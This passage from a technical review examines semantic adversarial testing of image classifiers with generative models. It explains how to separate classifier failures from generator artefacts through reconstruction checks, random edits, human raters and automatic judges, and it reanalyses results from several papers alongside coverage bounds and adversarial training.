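All four 2025 papers treat success on classifiers other than the surrogate as a sign of a strong attack. High success rates across classifiers may mean that the images expose a weakness the classifiers share. But they also occur when the search changes the image's true label. If the search has turned the burger into a banana, every good classifier will label the image "banana".

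Other classifiers can have a high error rate even when the attack has no effect on them. When Collins and colleagues ran AdvDiff with random wrong classes, it fooled the other classifiers 31.4% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 34.5% with Inception-v3 and 34.2% with ViT-H. These networks are very different, so it's odd that the rates are so close. Perhaps the classifiers get about a third of these generated images wrong anyway. We can't tell from the table of results, because it gives an error rate for real photographs (5.7%) but not for Stable Diffusion images made without an attack.

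By contrast, most other classifiers still labelled Song's confirmed digits correctly. The difference could be genuine, because digits are much easier than ImageNet and the newer methods include steps designed to fool several classifiers. It could also be partly because the other classifiers were tested only after Song's workers had removed the images that no longer showed the requested digit.

Among these methods, Song's is the only one whose main results depend on people labelling each image. Another neural network isn't a good substitute because, as Hu and colleagues argue, checking the images with a model such as CLIP would restrict the test to images on which CLIP is reliable. They instead compare each attacked image with a plain one, which is a good way to measure the attack's effect. But even if the classifier is right about the plain image, the attacked one may not still show the same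 thing, particularly if the two differ as much as SD-NAE's do.

### Vision-language models as targets

The same methods can test a model that answers questions about images. Hu and colleagues generated pictures of vehicles and asked "What is in the picture:" with police car, ambulance, taxi and school bus as the possible answers. A small CLIP model served as the surrogate, and the targets included two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each.

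| Model | Relative success without the forecast | Relative success with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (surrogate) | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2% | 35.1% |

The forecast roughly doubled the success rate on both vision-language models, but the test was probably very small. The percentages are consistent with about 40 pictures. Qwen's 35.1% would then be 13 errors on the 37 pictures it had answered correctly without an attack. Hu and colleagues list larger models among the targets still to be tested. The four answers also make the labels harder to judge than they seem, because a yellow car with a light on its roof could be a taxi or a badly drawn police car.

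## Checking whether the classifier or the generator failed

When the target classifier mislabels a generated image, the classifier may have failed, but the generator may also have damaged the image or turned it into a picture of something else. A tester can separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Run the original image through the generator without an edit, and classify the copy.
2. Apply random edits of the same size as the one the search found, and classify those images too.
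3. Ask people what the misclassified image shows, without telling them the intended answer.
4. Count an image as a confirmed failure only if it has passed the earlier steps.

Software can run the first two steps on every image, so people have fewer images left to look at.

### The unedited copy

If the classifier mislabels the unedited copy, reconstruction error is enough to explain the mistake, and the tester should drop the image or report it separately. If the classifier labels the copy correctly, reconstruction error didn't cause the failure alone, but it may have contributed. Suppose the classifier is 98% sure that a photograph shows a woman but only 55% sure about the copy. Even a small edit could then change the label, so it's better to compare the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

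This check can matter a lot, as the starting images in Maryam and colleagues' comparison of generators show. For the VAEs, they made these images by encoding and decoding 100 real test images per task, and the classifier labelled the copies before the search began.

| Task | Classifier's listed accuracy | VAE copies labelled correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99 |
| House numbers | 95.2% | 66 |
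| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 39 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 75.0% | 25 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 75.0% | 14 |

A tester who skipped the check would record 86 successful attacks on the teddy bears, even though no attack had been made. The classifier would probably get some of those 86 wrong on the original photographs too. The listed accuracy covers all classes, and the paper calls it training accuracy, so it may be too high for new photographs. But the VAE must cause most of the 86 errors. Maryam and colleagues discarded these images and started their searches only from the 14 that the classifier got right.

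Some recent papers report the same check. *DiffEx* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to explain what a classifier responds to, tested a male/female face classifier on generated copies and found it 99.5% accurate. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, compared the classifier's scores before and after reconstruction and found changes close to zero, although the generator reproduced small text poorly. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that answer questions about images, also checks the model's answer on the reconstruction of every starting image it samples.

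When an image is made from a random code, there is no original photograph to reconstruct. The equivalent check is to classify the image that the same code and prompt produce without an attack. Hu and colleagues' relative success rate uses this check.

### Random edits of the same size

The search may have found a specific weakness in the classifier, or the generator may produce misleading images whenever someone moves its controls that far. Random edits help to tell these apart. If the original attributes are $a^0$ and the search ended at $a^*$, the tester draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and classifies

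$$G\bigl(x,\;a^0+\|a^*-a^0\|\,u\bigr).$$

If most of these images keep their label, the size of the edit doesn't explain the failures. If their labels change about as often as those of the images found by the search, the search has added nothing, and the tester has measured how the classifier handles this generator's edits in general. That could still be a real weakness in the classifier. With one attribute there are only two directions, so the tester checks by moving the control equally far the other way.

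### Applying both checks to Joshi's results

Joshi and colleagues, who used gradients to search over a face's attributes, ran a similar test. For each face, they tried ten random settings and kept the image with the highest classification loss. With two classes, that image is misclassified if any of the ten is, so the accuracy is the share of faces that the classifier labeled correctly in all ten edited images. The table shows this accuracy for the male/female classifier, and lower accuracy means a more damaging attack.

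| Generator and attributes | After the optimised attack | After the worst of 10 random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network, age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Networks, three attributes | 1–3% | 81–89% |
| Chain: glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Chain: age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
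| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues write that random edits are "mostly classified correctly" and infer that the classifier tolerates the generators' low reconstruction error. The inference is reasonable for the Fader Networks, since even a chain of three, which reconstructs each face three times, left 93% of faces correctly labelled after ten random edits. It is wrong for AttGAN, where at least one of the ten random edits changed the label on 67.2% of faces when using five attributes and on 59.6% when using six.

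With five attributes, the optimised attack did far worse than random guessing. On at least 37.6% of the faces, a random setting fooled the classifier but the search didn't find one that did. A likely reason is that the search moves in steps of about 0.01 and can get stuck or run out of rounds, while a random setting can land anywhere in the range. With six attributes, the search did better than random guessing by one percentage point, or five faces out of 500. Joshi and colleagues credit the sixth attribute, eyebrows, with a drop of nearly 30 points in accuracy. But adding eyebrows made the attack weaker under random edits, so the drop probably has more to do with the optimiser than with eyebrows.

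So what caused the AttGAN errors? There are several candidates:

- AttGAN's copies may be bad enough that the classifier mislabels them without any edit.
- Random combinations of five or six controls may produce distorted faces.
- The edits may change how a person would label the face. Both AttGAN runs include a moustache control, which none of the Fader Network runs do, and a woman with a drawn-on moustache may simply look like a man.
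- The classifier may really fail on ordinary faces with pale skin or a different hair colour.

The missing control is the classifier's accuracy on the 500 AttGAN copies with every attribute unchanged. If that accuracy were about 33%, reconstruction error could explain the entire drop in accuracy under random edits. If it were above 95%, the errors would have to come from changing the attributes, and people would then need to look at the images to decide among the other explanations.

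The attack's success rates put a rough limit on how many copies the classifier had mislabelled before the search began. In the published algorithm, the search starts from the given attributes and stops once the label changes, so a face whose copy already had the wrong label should count as a success almost immediately. The five-attribute search succeeded on only 29.6% of faces. If the search ran as described, the classifier can't have mislabelled many more copies than that, so bad copies alone don't explain the 67.2% success rate with six attributes. But they could explain every success with five attributes and about half of those with six.

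The single-attribute results look much better, because the search fooled the classifier far more often than random edits did. The nose-shape search succeeded on 86% of faces, while ten random values succeeded on only 10%. That gap is surprisingly large, because ten random values between −3 and 3 should cover the range of one control fairly well. If both used the same range, the label would typically have to flip in a band covering only about 1% of it. Joshi and colleagues describe the random values only as samples from the parameter space, so they may have come from a smaller range. Otherwise, the flips must happen at the very end of the range. Either way, the random edits were mostly weaker than the search's edits, so they don't rule out that any nose edit as strong as the search's spoils the face.

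### Asking people what the image shows

Neither automatic check can detect when the generator has drawn a good image of the wrong thing, so the tester needs human raters. Asking them "Is this a 5?" about a doubtful scribble reveals which answer would make the image useful. Letting them choose from the ten digits and "not a digit" avoids this.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two annotators judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class. They were told that class but not the classifier's output or the generator's settings. They accepted only 11 of 25 misclassified digits from an unrestricted GAN search. Keeping the latent codes closer to the average raised the accepted share to 80% at the best setting. Both figures might have been lower if the annotators had been asked to identify the class themselves.

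It also matters that people check the misclassified images rather than a random sample. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits photographs with a diffusion model and a language model, checked both. People found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen edits kept their label. Only 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong kept theirs, so about one in six apparent classifier failures was false.

Raters will disagree about some images, and a tester who drops those images hides how many there were. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead gives raters an "Unsure" option and reports the share of such answers as an ambiguity score. It also scores realism separately, since a cartoon of a dog still shows a dog but isn't a fair test of a classifier for photographs.

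People can miss flaws too. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) collected almost 750,000 judgements from about 50,000 participants on whether images were real or generated. Accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, what kind of artefact it contained and how long people saw the image. A quick look is probably enough to recognise a teddy bear, but not to notice that the generator has distorted the hand holding it.

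In a study where raters judged whether images looked modified, Fazlija and colleagues observed that the diffusion attack ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. A tester has no good reason to assume that the original label still applies after an attack like this.

*VENOM* (2025) acknowledges that attacks can't be compared fairly unless people first remove the corrupted images, and concludes that success against the white-box classifier is the only reliable measure. But corrupted images can fool that classifier just as easily, so the white-box success rate needs the same filtering.

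### From a 99% success rate to 39 confirmed failures

In a December 2024 study, Maryam and colleagues tested a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model with the same genetic search on five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ImageNet teddy bears, and ImageNet pizzas.

The search begins with 25 slightly altered versions of a starting code. It generates an image from each and scores it by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A negative score means the classifier has misclassified the image, so the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten lowest-scoring codes, joins parts of them to make new ones, adds random noise, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. The noise doubles after a round without improvement. Maryam and colleagues ran everything twice, with an initial noise level of either a ten-thousandth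 or a thousandth of the range of values in the codes.

Two people from a pool of 364 judged each image. They weren't told the intended answer, and either picked a class from a list or said that the image didn't belong to the domain. For ImageNet, the list contained the expected class, the classifier's eight most common answers, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

These are the results for teddy bears at the small step, from 100 starting images per generator:

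| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified before the search | 14 | 85 | 87 |
| Misclassified after it | 14 | 85 | 86 |
| Also judged valid | 11 | 63 | 79 |
| Also label-preserving | 9 | 23 | 39 |

The diffusion model's attack succeeds on 86 of the 87 usable starting images, or 98.9%. Seven of the 86 resulting images are excluded because the two raters didn't both accept them as valid. Another 40 look like real objects but no longer count as teddy bears. That leaves 39 confirmed classifier failures, or 45% of the starting images. Most of the excluded images had changed labels, which no measure of realism would have detected.

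The best generator depends on whether the tester is short of labelled photographs, raters' time or computing time. The diffusion model found the most failures per 100 starting images. The VAE had the highest share of confirmed failures, at 9 out of 14, so it wastes the least of the raters' time. At the listed speeds, generating one image at a time, the VAE would need about six seconds for each confirmed failure and the diffusion model about an hour and a half. A tester with plenty of labelled photographs could therefore accept that the VAE loses 86 out of 100 at the start. However, the VAE's results apply only to the few photographs whose copies the classifier still recognised.

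The next table gives the confirmed failures for every task, with the small step first and the large step second.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

On handwritten digits, the simpler generators did much better than the diffusion model at the large step, and no generator found more than six failures at the small step. On the three tasks with photographs of objects, the diffusion model led at both steps, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to "32×" more labels than the GAN at the large step, but their table gives 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, about seven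 times as many.

They also found no clear evidence, across all the generators, that larger steps harm validity or labels. On house numbers, however, when the diffusion model took larger steps, misclassifications rose from 66 to 95 while confirmed failures fell from 15 to 4, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the worse setting.

The generators being compared also differed in their training. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had already been trained on a huge collection of images before Maryam and colleagues tuned it. For ImageNet, they tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizzas, while the VAE and GAN each covered all 1,000 classes. The diffusion model's lead on ImageNet may come as much from this extra training and specialisation as from diffusion itself.

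Only the VAE started from images with known labels. For the GAN and the diffusion model, the only check that a starting image showed the requested class was that the target classifier gave it that label. If the generator had produced an image of a different class and the classifier still gave the requested label, the search would have started from a mislabeled image.

Maryam and colleagues say they excluded images that raters disagreed on, but they divide the number of valid images by the number of all misclassified images, so a disputed image lowers the score as much as a rejected one. A generator that makes ambiguous images therefore gets the same low score as one that makes nonsense.

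The diffusion model's guidance scale controls how closely it follows the prompt. The paper gives a scale of 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search, and says this helps the images keep their label as the search runs. By the paper's own description, a lower scale does the opposite, so either the numbers or the explanation must be reversed. If the numbers are right, the same code would give a different image once the search began, even with no noise added. Redrawing each starting code at 1.4 and classifying the result would control for this. Without that control, we can't tell how many of the diffusion model's images were misclassified, or lost their label, because of the change of scale.

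### Automatic validators and people

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two automatic validators with 220 human assessors on misclassified images from five test generation tools.

Both validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the target classifier. The VAE should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an image as invalid. SelfOracle sets its error threshold to reject only about 0.01% of ordinary images. DAIV needs a second set of images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothes when the domain is digits, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

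Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but the results for Sinvad, a tool that changes one number of the latent code at a time, are less encouraging. For ImageNet, they used BigGAN as Sinvad's generator and had it produce 20 misclassified pizzas. Both validators accepted all 20. The two human assessors agreed on only 10, accepting 6 and rejecting 4, and 5 of the 6 they accepted still showed a pizza. The share of valid images is therefore 30% if the disputed ones are all counted as invalid and 80% if they are all counted as valid.

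On house numbers, the validators again accepted all 100 of Sinvad's images. People agreed on 74 and accepted 67, but only 9% of those 67 still showed the intended digit, a 5. That leaves about six confirmed failures from 100 misclassified images. The others were mostly convincing pictures of some other digit, which the classifier may have labelled correctly.

Riccio and Tonella attribute the validators' failure on Sinvad's pizzas to the variety of images in ImageNet. ImageNet contains so many textures and edges that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost anything, including a meaningless patchwork of them. Sinvad's generator was trained on the same kind of images, so its output is full of familiar detail even when the whole picture makes no sense. The validators also missed invalid images of digits. Across the three tasks, people agreed that 26 images from the two tools based on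 generative models were invalid, and neither validator rejected any of them.

The 78% is therefore misleading for this kind of test. On ImageNet, the validators reached 87% simply by accepting every image from every tool. They also reject valid images. One tool redraws house numbers as plain black-and-white shapes, which people often still recognised. SelfOracle rejected all 46 that people had accepted, because nothing in its training data looked like them.

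BigGAN alone doesn't explain Sinvad's results. Another tool, Feature Perturbations, used the same generator and also made 20 misclassified pizza images. People accepted all 20 as valid, and all 20 still showed a pizza. Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generator's early layers and keeps the values within the range seen in training, which Sinvad didn't do. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably the reason for the difference. With only 20 images per tool, the evidence is thin, but it suggests that how a tool searches a generator matters as much as which generator it uses.

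A validator can also learn directly from human labels. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of how an altered image differs from its original, and uses active learning to choose which images people label. The validator's average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than the baselines'. It decides only whether an image is valid, so it wouldn't have caught Sinvad's house numbers.

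### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can identify what an image shows, so unlike a VAE, it can check the label. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) used GPT-4o to check 78,872 generated images, each meant to show a particular answer to a question. GPT-4o found that 16,992 of them (21.5%) didn't show the intended answer. It found the answer written on another 12,207, which matters if the target model can read text. The images didn't come from a search for misclassifications, so these are the generator's ordinary mistakes.

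The judge was asked, "Does this image show a {label}?" *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that a vision-language judge is more likely to say yes when asked about one named category at a time, so the 21.5% may be too low. The paper's remedy is to list all the categories at once and make the judge justify each one it selects, with "not shown" as the default. This is much like giving human raters a list of digits instead of asking them about a 5.

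*VLTest* gives its judge the original input, the correct answer and the altered input. The judge decides whether the answer is preserved, changed or impossible to give because the input is no longer meaningful. It can also abstain, and abstentions never confirm a failure. The judge isn't given the tested model's output at this stage, so that output can't influence the verdict. But it has the correct answer, which leaves room for the bias that *Pristine Models* describes.

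It is less clear how far these judges can be trusted on realism. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had several vision-language models judge real and altered images. Agreement between them, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. Gemini accepted the most real images (99.4%) but the fewest altered ones (43.8%). It may have detected flaws that the others missed, or it may have rejected good images because of harmless traces left by the generator. The study included no human raters, so it can't show which explanation is right. The paper recommends using the scores only to rank methods.

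Before using such a judge, a tester should compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of misclassified images, including some the judge accepted and some it rejected. A random sample of edits would make the judge look better than it is. On *DILLEMA*'s 300 random edits, a judge that accepted everything would have been right 299 times.

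## What the results say about real images

Most testers want to know how a classifier handles photographs, but even a confirmed failure in these tests is on a generated image. A classifier that errs on generated faces with glasses may have no trouble with photographs of people wearing glasses, while one that shows no failures in the test may still fail on photographs unlike anything the generator can produce. Whether failures carry over to photographs is a separate question from whether the absence of failures does, and evidence on one is little help in answering the other.

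### From generated failures to real ones

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) compares error rates on generated images and photographs with roughly the same content. The study used eight ImageNet classes, four of bears and four of big cats, with 1,300 photographs in each. A vision-language model described every photograph, and four generators took the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 photographs. HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated only 1,000 because it needed so much computing power.

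The researchers trained a classifier to tell the photographs from the generated images. They built it on V-JEPA, a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet, so it couldn't simply recognise photographs from its training. The classifier was very accurate but not perfect, even though many of the generated images look photorealistic to people.

They also trained classifiers to be right about generated images and wrong about photographs, by inverting the labels of the photographs. (The task was presumably to tell bears from big cats, since inverting a label only makes sense with two classes.) The error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs, so such a classifier would have seemed nearly perfect if tested on generated images alone.

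Ordinary training gave a more reassuring result. Odunlami's group built 90 networks from 14 families, with randomly chosen depth, width and other settings, and trained them only on correctly labelled generated images. For each generator, they compared the networks' error rates on new generated images with those on photographs. The two rates lay close to a straight line. The fit was closest for Qwen-Image, where the line accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on photographs ($r^2 = 0.92$).

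These findings are compatible. Suppose generated fur is always slightly too smooth. A classifier that uses only fur texture can separate generated images from photographs, and one that uses only the animal's shape can label bears and cats equally well in both. The deliberately bad classifier uses both cues. It labels by shape when the fur is smooth and gives the opposite label otherwise. Ordinary training on generated images never rewards that reversal, because all the fur in them is smooth. Odunlami and colleagues likewise attribute the correlation to tendencies of neural networks and their training, since the data alone can't explain it. They leave open why those tendencies lead to such good results.

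The two error rates can differ widely even with an $r^2$ of 0.92. If the rate on photographs were always 20 points plus twice the rate on generated images, $r^2$ would be 1. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures mislabelled 2.1% of new pictures from the same generator and 90.1% of photographs. That comparison used 200 classes and only class names as prompts, so the gap for bears and cats was probably smaller.

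The correlation also compares whole networks, some of which are worse than others at everything. Suppose a network mislabels 100 of 1,000 generated images and 100 of the 1,000 matching photographs. The failures could involve the same 100 scenes or entirely different ones, and both error rates would be 10% either way. A semantic adversarial test identifies particular failures, so the tester needs to know whether the same scenes also fail as photographs.

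The correlation is less relevant to adversarial tests for two more reasons. The 90 networks learned from generated images, while most target classifiers learn from photographs. There was also no search for failures. An adversarial search keeps whatever changes the label, including features that photographs don't have, such as over-smooth fur, so agreement is probably weaker for the failures it finds.

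The matched images would allow a more direct check, which Odunlami and colleagues don't report. A tester could take the generated images that the classifier gets wrong and see how often it also gets the matching photograph wrong. If the classifier's error rate on all photographs is 8%, the generated failures are informative if it gets 40% of the matching photographs wrong, but not if it gets only 8% wrong. An edited face usually has no matching photograph, but the tester can collect photographs of people with and without glasses and compare the error rates.

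### What coverage allows when the search finds nothing

Let $c$ be the share of real cases that the generator can produce, $r$ the classifier's failure rate on those cases and $u$ its failure rate on the rest. The true failure rate is

$$F = cr+(1-c)u.$$

The test provides no information about $u$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$cr \;\le\; F \;\le\; cr+(1-c).$$

With $c=0.8$ and $r=0.05$, the true failure rate is between 4% and 24%. The range is 20 points wide because the generator misses 20% of real cases, and testing more generated images doesn't narrow it. Even if the classifier never fails on generated images, the true rate could be as high as 20%. Showing that the classifier fails less than 1% of the time would require a generator that covers more than 99% of real cases.

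Odunlami and colleagues prove that even unlimited generated data can't rule out the upper limit. A flexible enough classifier can be almost as good as possible on everything the generator produces and almost as bad as possible on everything the generator misses.

How much a generator's gaps matter in practice depends on which cases it misses. In a toy experiment, Odunlami and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes on either side of a straight line, and gradually moved the generated training data away from the real data. When they moved it along the line, the typical error on real data stayed well below chance even after the generated and real data no longer overlapped, but when they moved it across the line, one class disappeared from the training data and the error jumped to chance. A target classifier trained on photographs may also have learned about cases that the generator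 misses, so its true failure rate could be well below 24%.

The bound assumes, among other things, that each kind of case is as common among the generated images as among the covered real ones. Suppose the classifier fails on half of all faces with glasses and on no others. If 10% of the covered real faces have glasses, $r$ is 5%. If only 2% of the generated faces do, the test gives 1%. The tester can correct this by measuring the failure rate separately for each attribute and weighting each rate by the attribute's share of the covered real images. A cruder correction is possible if no kind of case is more than $k$ times as common among the covered real images as among the generated ones. In that case, $r$ is at most $k$ times the measured rate. In this example $k$ is 5, so the upper limit is 5%, which is the true value of $r$.

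A search for failures doesn't preserve these weights, so its success rate can't be used as $r$. Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model produced confirmed failures from 39 of 100 starting images of teddy bears, but this doesn't mean that the classifier fails on 39% of teddy bears. The tester can either estimate $r$ from random images or redefine failure so that a photograph counts whenever some permitted edit of it fools the classifier. Under that definition, the bound applies to the share of photographs with such an edit.

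With that definition, the search must also find every failure. If it finds only half of them, the true $r$ in the example is 10% and the range becomes 8% to 28%. The original lower limit of 4% still holds if people have confirmed the failures, but the upper limit of 24% doesn't.

The value of $c$ is uncertain too, because it comes from imperfect measures such as recall. If $c$ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the range widens to between 3.5% and 33.5%.

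The hardest assumption to defend is that the classifier treats a generated image and the matching photograph the same way. Odunlami's group could separate photographs from generated images almost perfectly, which suggests that generators reproduce almost no photographs exactly. If only exact reproductions counted as covered, $c$ would be close to zero and the bound would allow anything from 0% to 100%. Practical measures count a photograph as covered if a generated image lies close to it, but this helps only if the classifier classifies both images the same way.

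Odunlami and colleagues give a condition under which this works for two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, whose sign decides the class, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of the two classes, with a corresponding limit $L^*$. If the classifier gives the best possible answer on a generated image $x$, it also does so on every image closer than

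$$\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

The classifier's error rate then exceeds the best achievable rate by at most the share of real images outside all these neighbourhoods. With $|f(x)|=2$, $L=4$, $|f^*(x)|=3$ and $L^*=10$, the neighbourhood has a radius of 0.3. For a deep network the radius is probably tiny, because pixel attacks show that its score can change very quickly. The true log-odds are unknown for photographs, so a tester can't easily calculate this bound.

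A few photographs of the cases the generator misses can help more than thousands of extra generated images. Suppose the tester collects 200 such photographs at random, and the classifier gets 30 wrong. The estimate of $u$ is then 15%, and the estimated true failure rate in the original example is $4\%+0.2\times15\%=7\%$.

### Training on the generator's hardest images

Training a classifier on generated failures can also show whether they matter for photographs. If a search finds only flaws in the generator, training on the generated images shouldn't make the classifier much better on real ones.

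Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, tried this with StyleGAN. They divided a face's latent code into a coarse part $z_\parallel$, which controls features such as pose, and a fine part $z_\perp$, which mainly controls colouring. Their method, AdvMix, keeps the coarse part and searches for the fine part that is hardest for the classifier:

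$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\bigl(f_\theta(G(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the original label. The method assumes that the fine part doesn't affect the correct label. This is plausible for smiling, since a different skin tone or make-up doesn't change whether someone is smiling.

StyleGAN has no encoder, so Gowal and colleagues found a code for each real photograph by gradient search. The search starts from the average code and compares each generated face with the photograph, pixel by pixel and in three layers of a trained classifier. Many codes produce the same face, but some no longer work well when their fine part changes. The search therefore also replaces the fine part with a random one and penalises differences between the resulting face and the photograph in the same three layers.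 Their sample implementation runs the search for 2,000 steps per photograph.

During training, AdvMix starts from five random fine parts for each face and adjusts them with the classifier's gradient. The table shows accuracy on CelebA. "Random mixing" uses the same generator but picks the fine part at random. The last two columns show the trained classifier's accuracy under an attack that searches from ten random starts.

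| Attribute | Photographs, ordinary training | Photographs, random mixing | Photographs, AdvMix | Under search, ordinary training | Under search, AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 96.49% | 96.70% | 97.56% | 40.35% | 84.29% |
| Smiling | 90.22% | 90.36% | 92.29% | 18.60% | 74.55% |
| No. 3 | 83.52% | 84.49% | 85.65% | 3.31% | 69.55% |
| No. 4 | 78.05% | 76.41% | 79.47% | 0.23% | 47.95% |

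AdvMix improved accuracy on photographs by 1.1 to 2.1 points for all four attributes. For smiling, this removed 21% of the errors. Random mixing helped less and reduced accuracy on the fourth attribute, so the search seems to have been useful. Unrealistic changes to the training images can also help. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reached 85.67% on the third attribute, slightly better than AdvMix.

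The gains under search were far larger, at 44 to 66 points. Most of the failures that AdvMix learned to avoid therefore seem to have had little effect on accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some may not have been failures, because the edit may have changed the correct label. Readers can't judge whether a change in colouring could do this, because Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other three attributes as sensitive, and the researchers don't report asking people to check the labels. They also give no accuracy for the unedited copies, so reconstruction error may account for some of the failures.

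An experiment with coloured digits shows that an adversarial search can make up for cases that are rare in the generator's output. The digits could be red, green or blue, and the test set contained all three colours equally often. When 99.9% of StyleGAN's training images were red, accuracy was 85.00% with AdvMix and 53.56% with random mixing. When the colours were balanced, random mixing was slightly better, at 88.55% compared with 85.07%. AdvMix can make up for rare colours because it searches for images that are difficult for the classifier. But if the generator could not produce blue digits at all, the search would find none, and the training would do nothing specific to prepare the classifier for blue.

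### Learning which changes to allow

StyleGAN's split between coarse and fine features may not match the changes a tester cares about. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn the changes from pairs of images, such as the same scene with and without fog. Their generator $g$ is a conditional VAE that takes the original image $x$ and a code $z$. It defines a perturbation set, which contains every permitted version of $x$:

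$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* sets two conditions for a good perturbation set. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain a close approximation of the real altered image $\tilde x$, which matters for a worst-case search. Sufficient likelihood requires $\tilde x$ to have a high enough average probability over random codes, which matters for training on random samples.

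Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional VAE satisfies both. During training, an encoder computes a range of codes from both images in a pair, while a second network predicts the range from the original alone. Suppose the average squared error over the encoder's codes is at most $E$. A ball that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of these codes, by probability, must then include at least one with an error no greater than $E/(1-\alpha)$, or the average would exceed $E$. If the two networks' predictions are also similar, this code can't be far from the centre of the perturbation set. The required radius is

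$$\epsilon = Bs+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},$$

where $s$ is the radius of the ball for a standard normal distribution, $K_i$ limits the mismatch between the two networks for the $i$-th number in the code, and $B$ approaches 1 as the mismatch disappears.

The proof assumes normal distributions with independent components, and it applies only to pairs for which the error and the mismatch are small. A tester can check this condition on new pairs, but not for kinds of change that nobody has collected. For example, the proof gives no guarantee for snow if the generator was trained only on fog and blur.

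The theorem also doesn't rule out bad images in the set, because an error that is small on average can still be huge for a few codes. Wong and Kolter choose the radius from the largest distance they observe on validation pairs, since they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small. A larger set can include more bad images, so some failures found in it may be false alarms.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, and on a network that labels the material of each pixel in photographs of rooms and other scenes taken under 25 lighting conditions. The table gives accuracy on the actual altered images and on the worst images a search found in the largest perturbation set.

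| Training images | Corruptions, actual | Corruptions, worst generated | Lighting, actual | Lighting, worst generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals or one lighting angle | 67.0% | 10.1% | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Actual altered images | 87.7% | 17.8% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random generated images | 90.5% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst generated images | 90.3% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 35.4% |

For the corruptions, training on generated images worked better than training on actual corrupted ones. This was also true for three kinds of corruption left out of training, where accuracy was 89.6% with random generated images and 85.0% with actual ones. Training on the worst generated images raised accuracy by 12 points on the generator's own images but didn't raise it on the 12 actual corruptions.

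The lighting results are less favourable. The network trained on the worst generated images was the most robust to generated lighting, but it was 3.5 points less accurate under actual lighting than the network trained on photographs. A tester who measured robustness only on generated images would have chosen the wrong network for ordinary use.

Recent theoretical results on training with generated images also depend on how closely those images match real ones. Odunlami and colleagues describe a 2025 bound by Nguyen and colleagues for models that learn from real and generated images together. A 2026 bound by Shidani and colleagues uses the distance between the real and generated distributions to find the best mix of the two. Both bounds apply to training that includes real data, which can supply some of the cases the generator misses.

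### What a certificate covers

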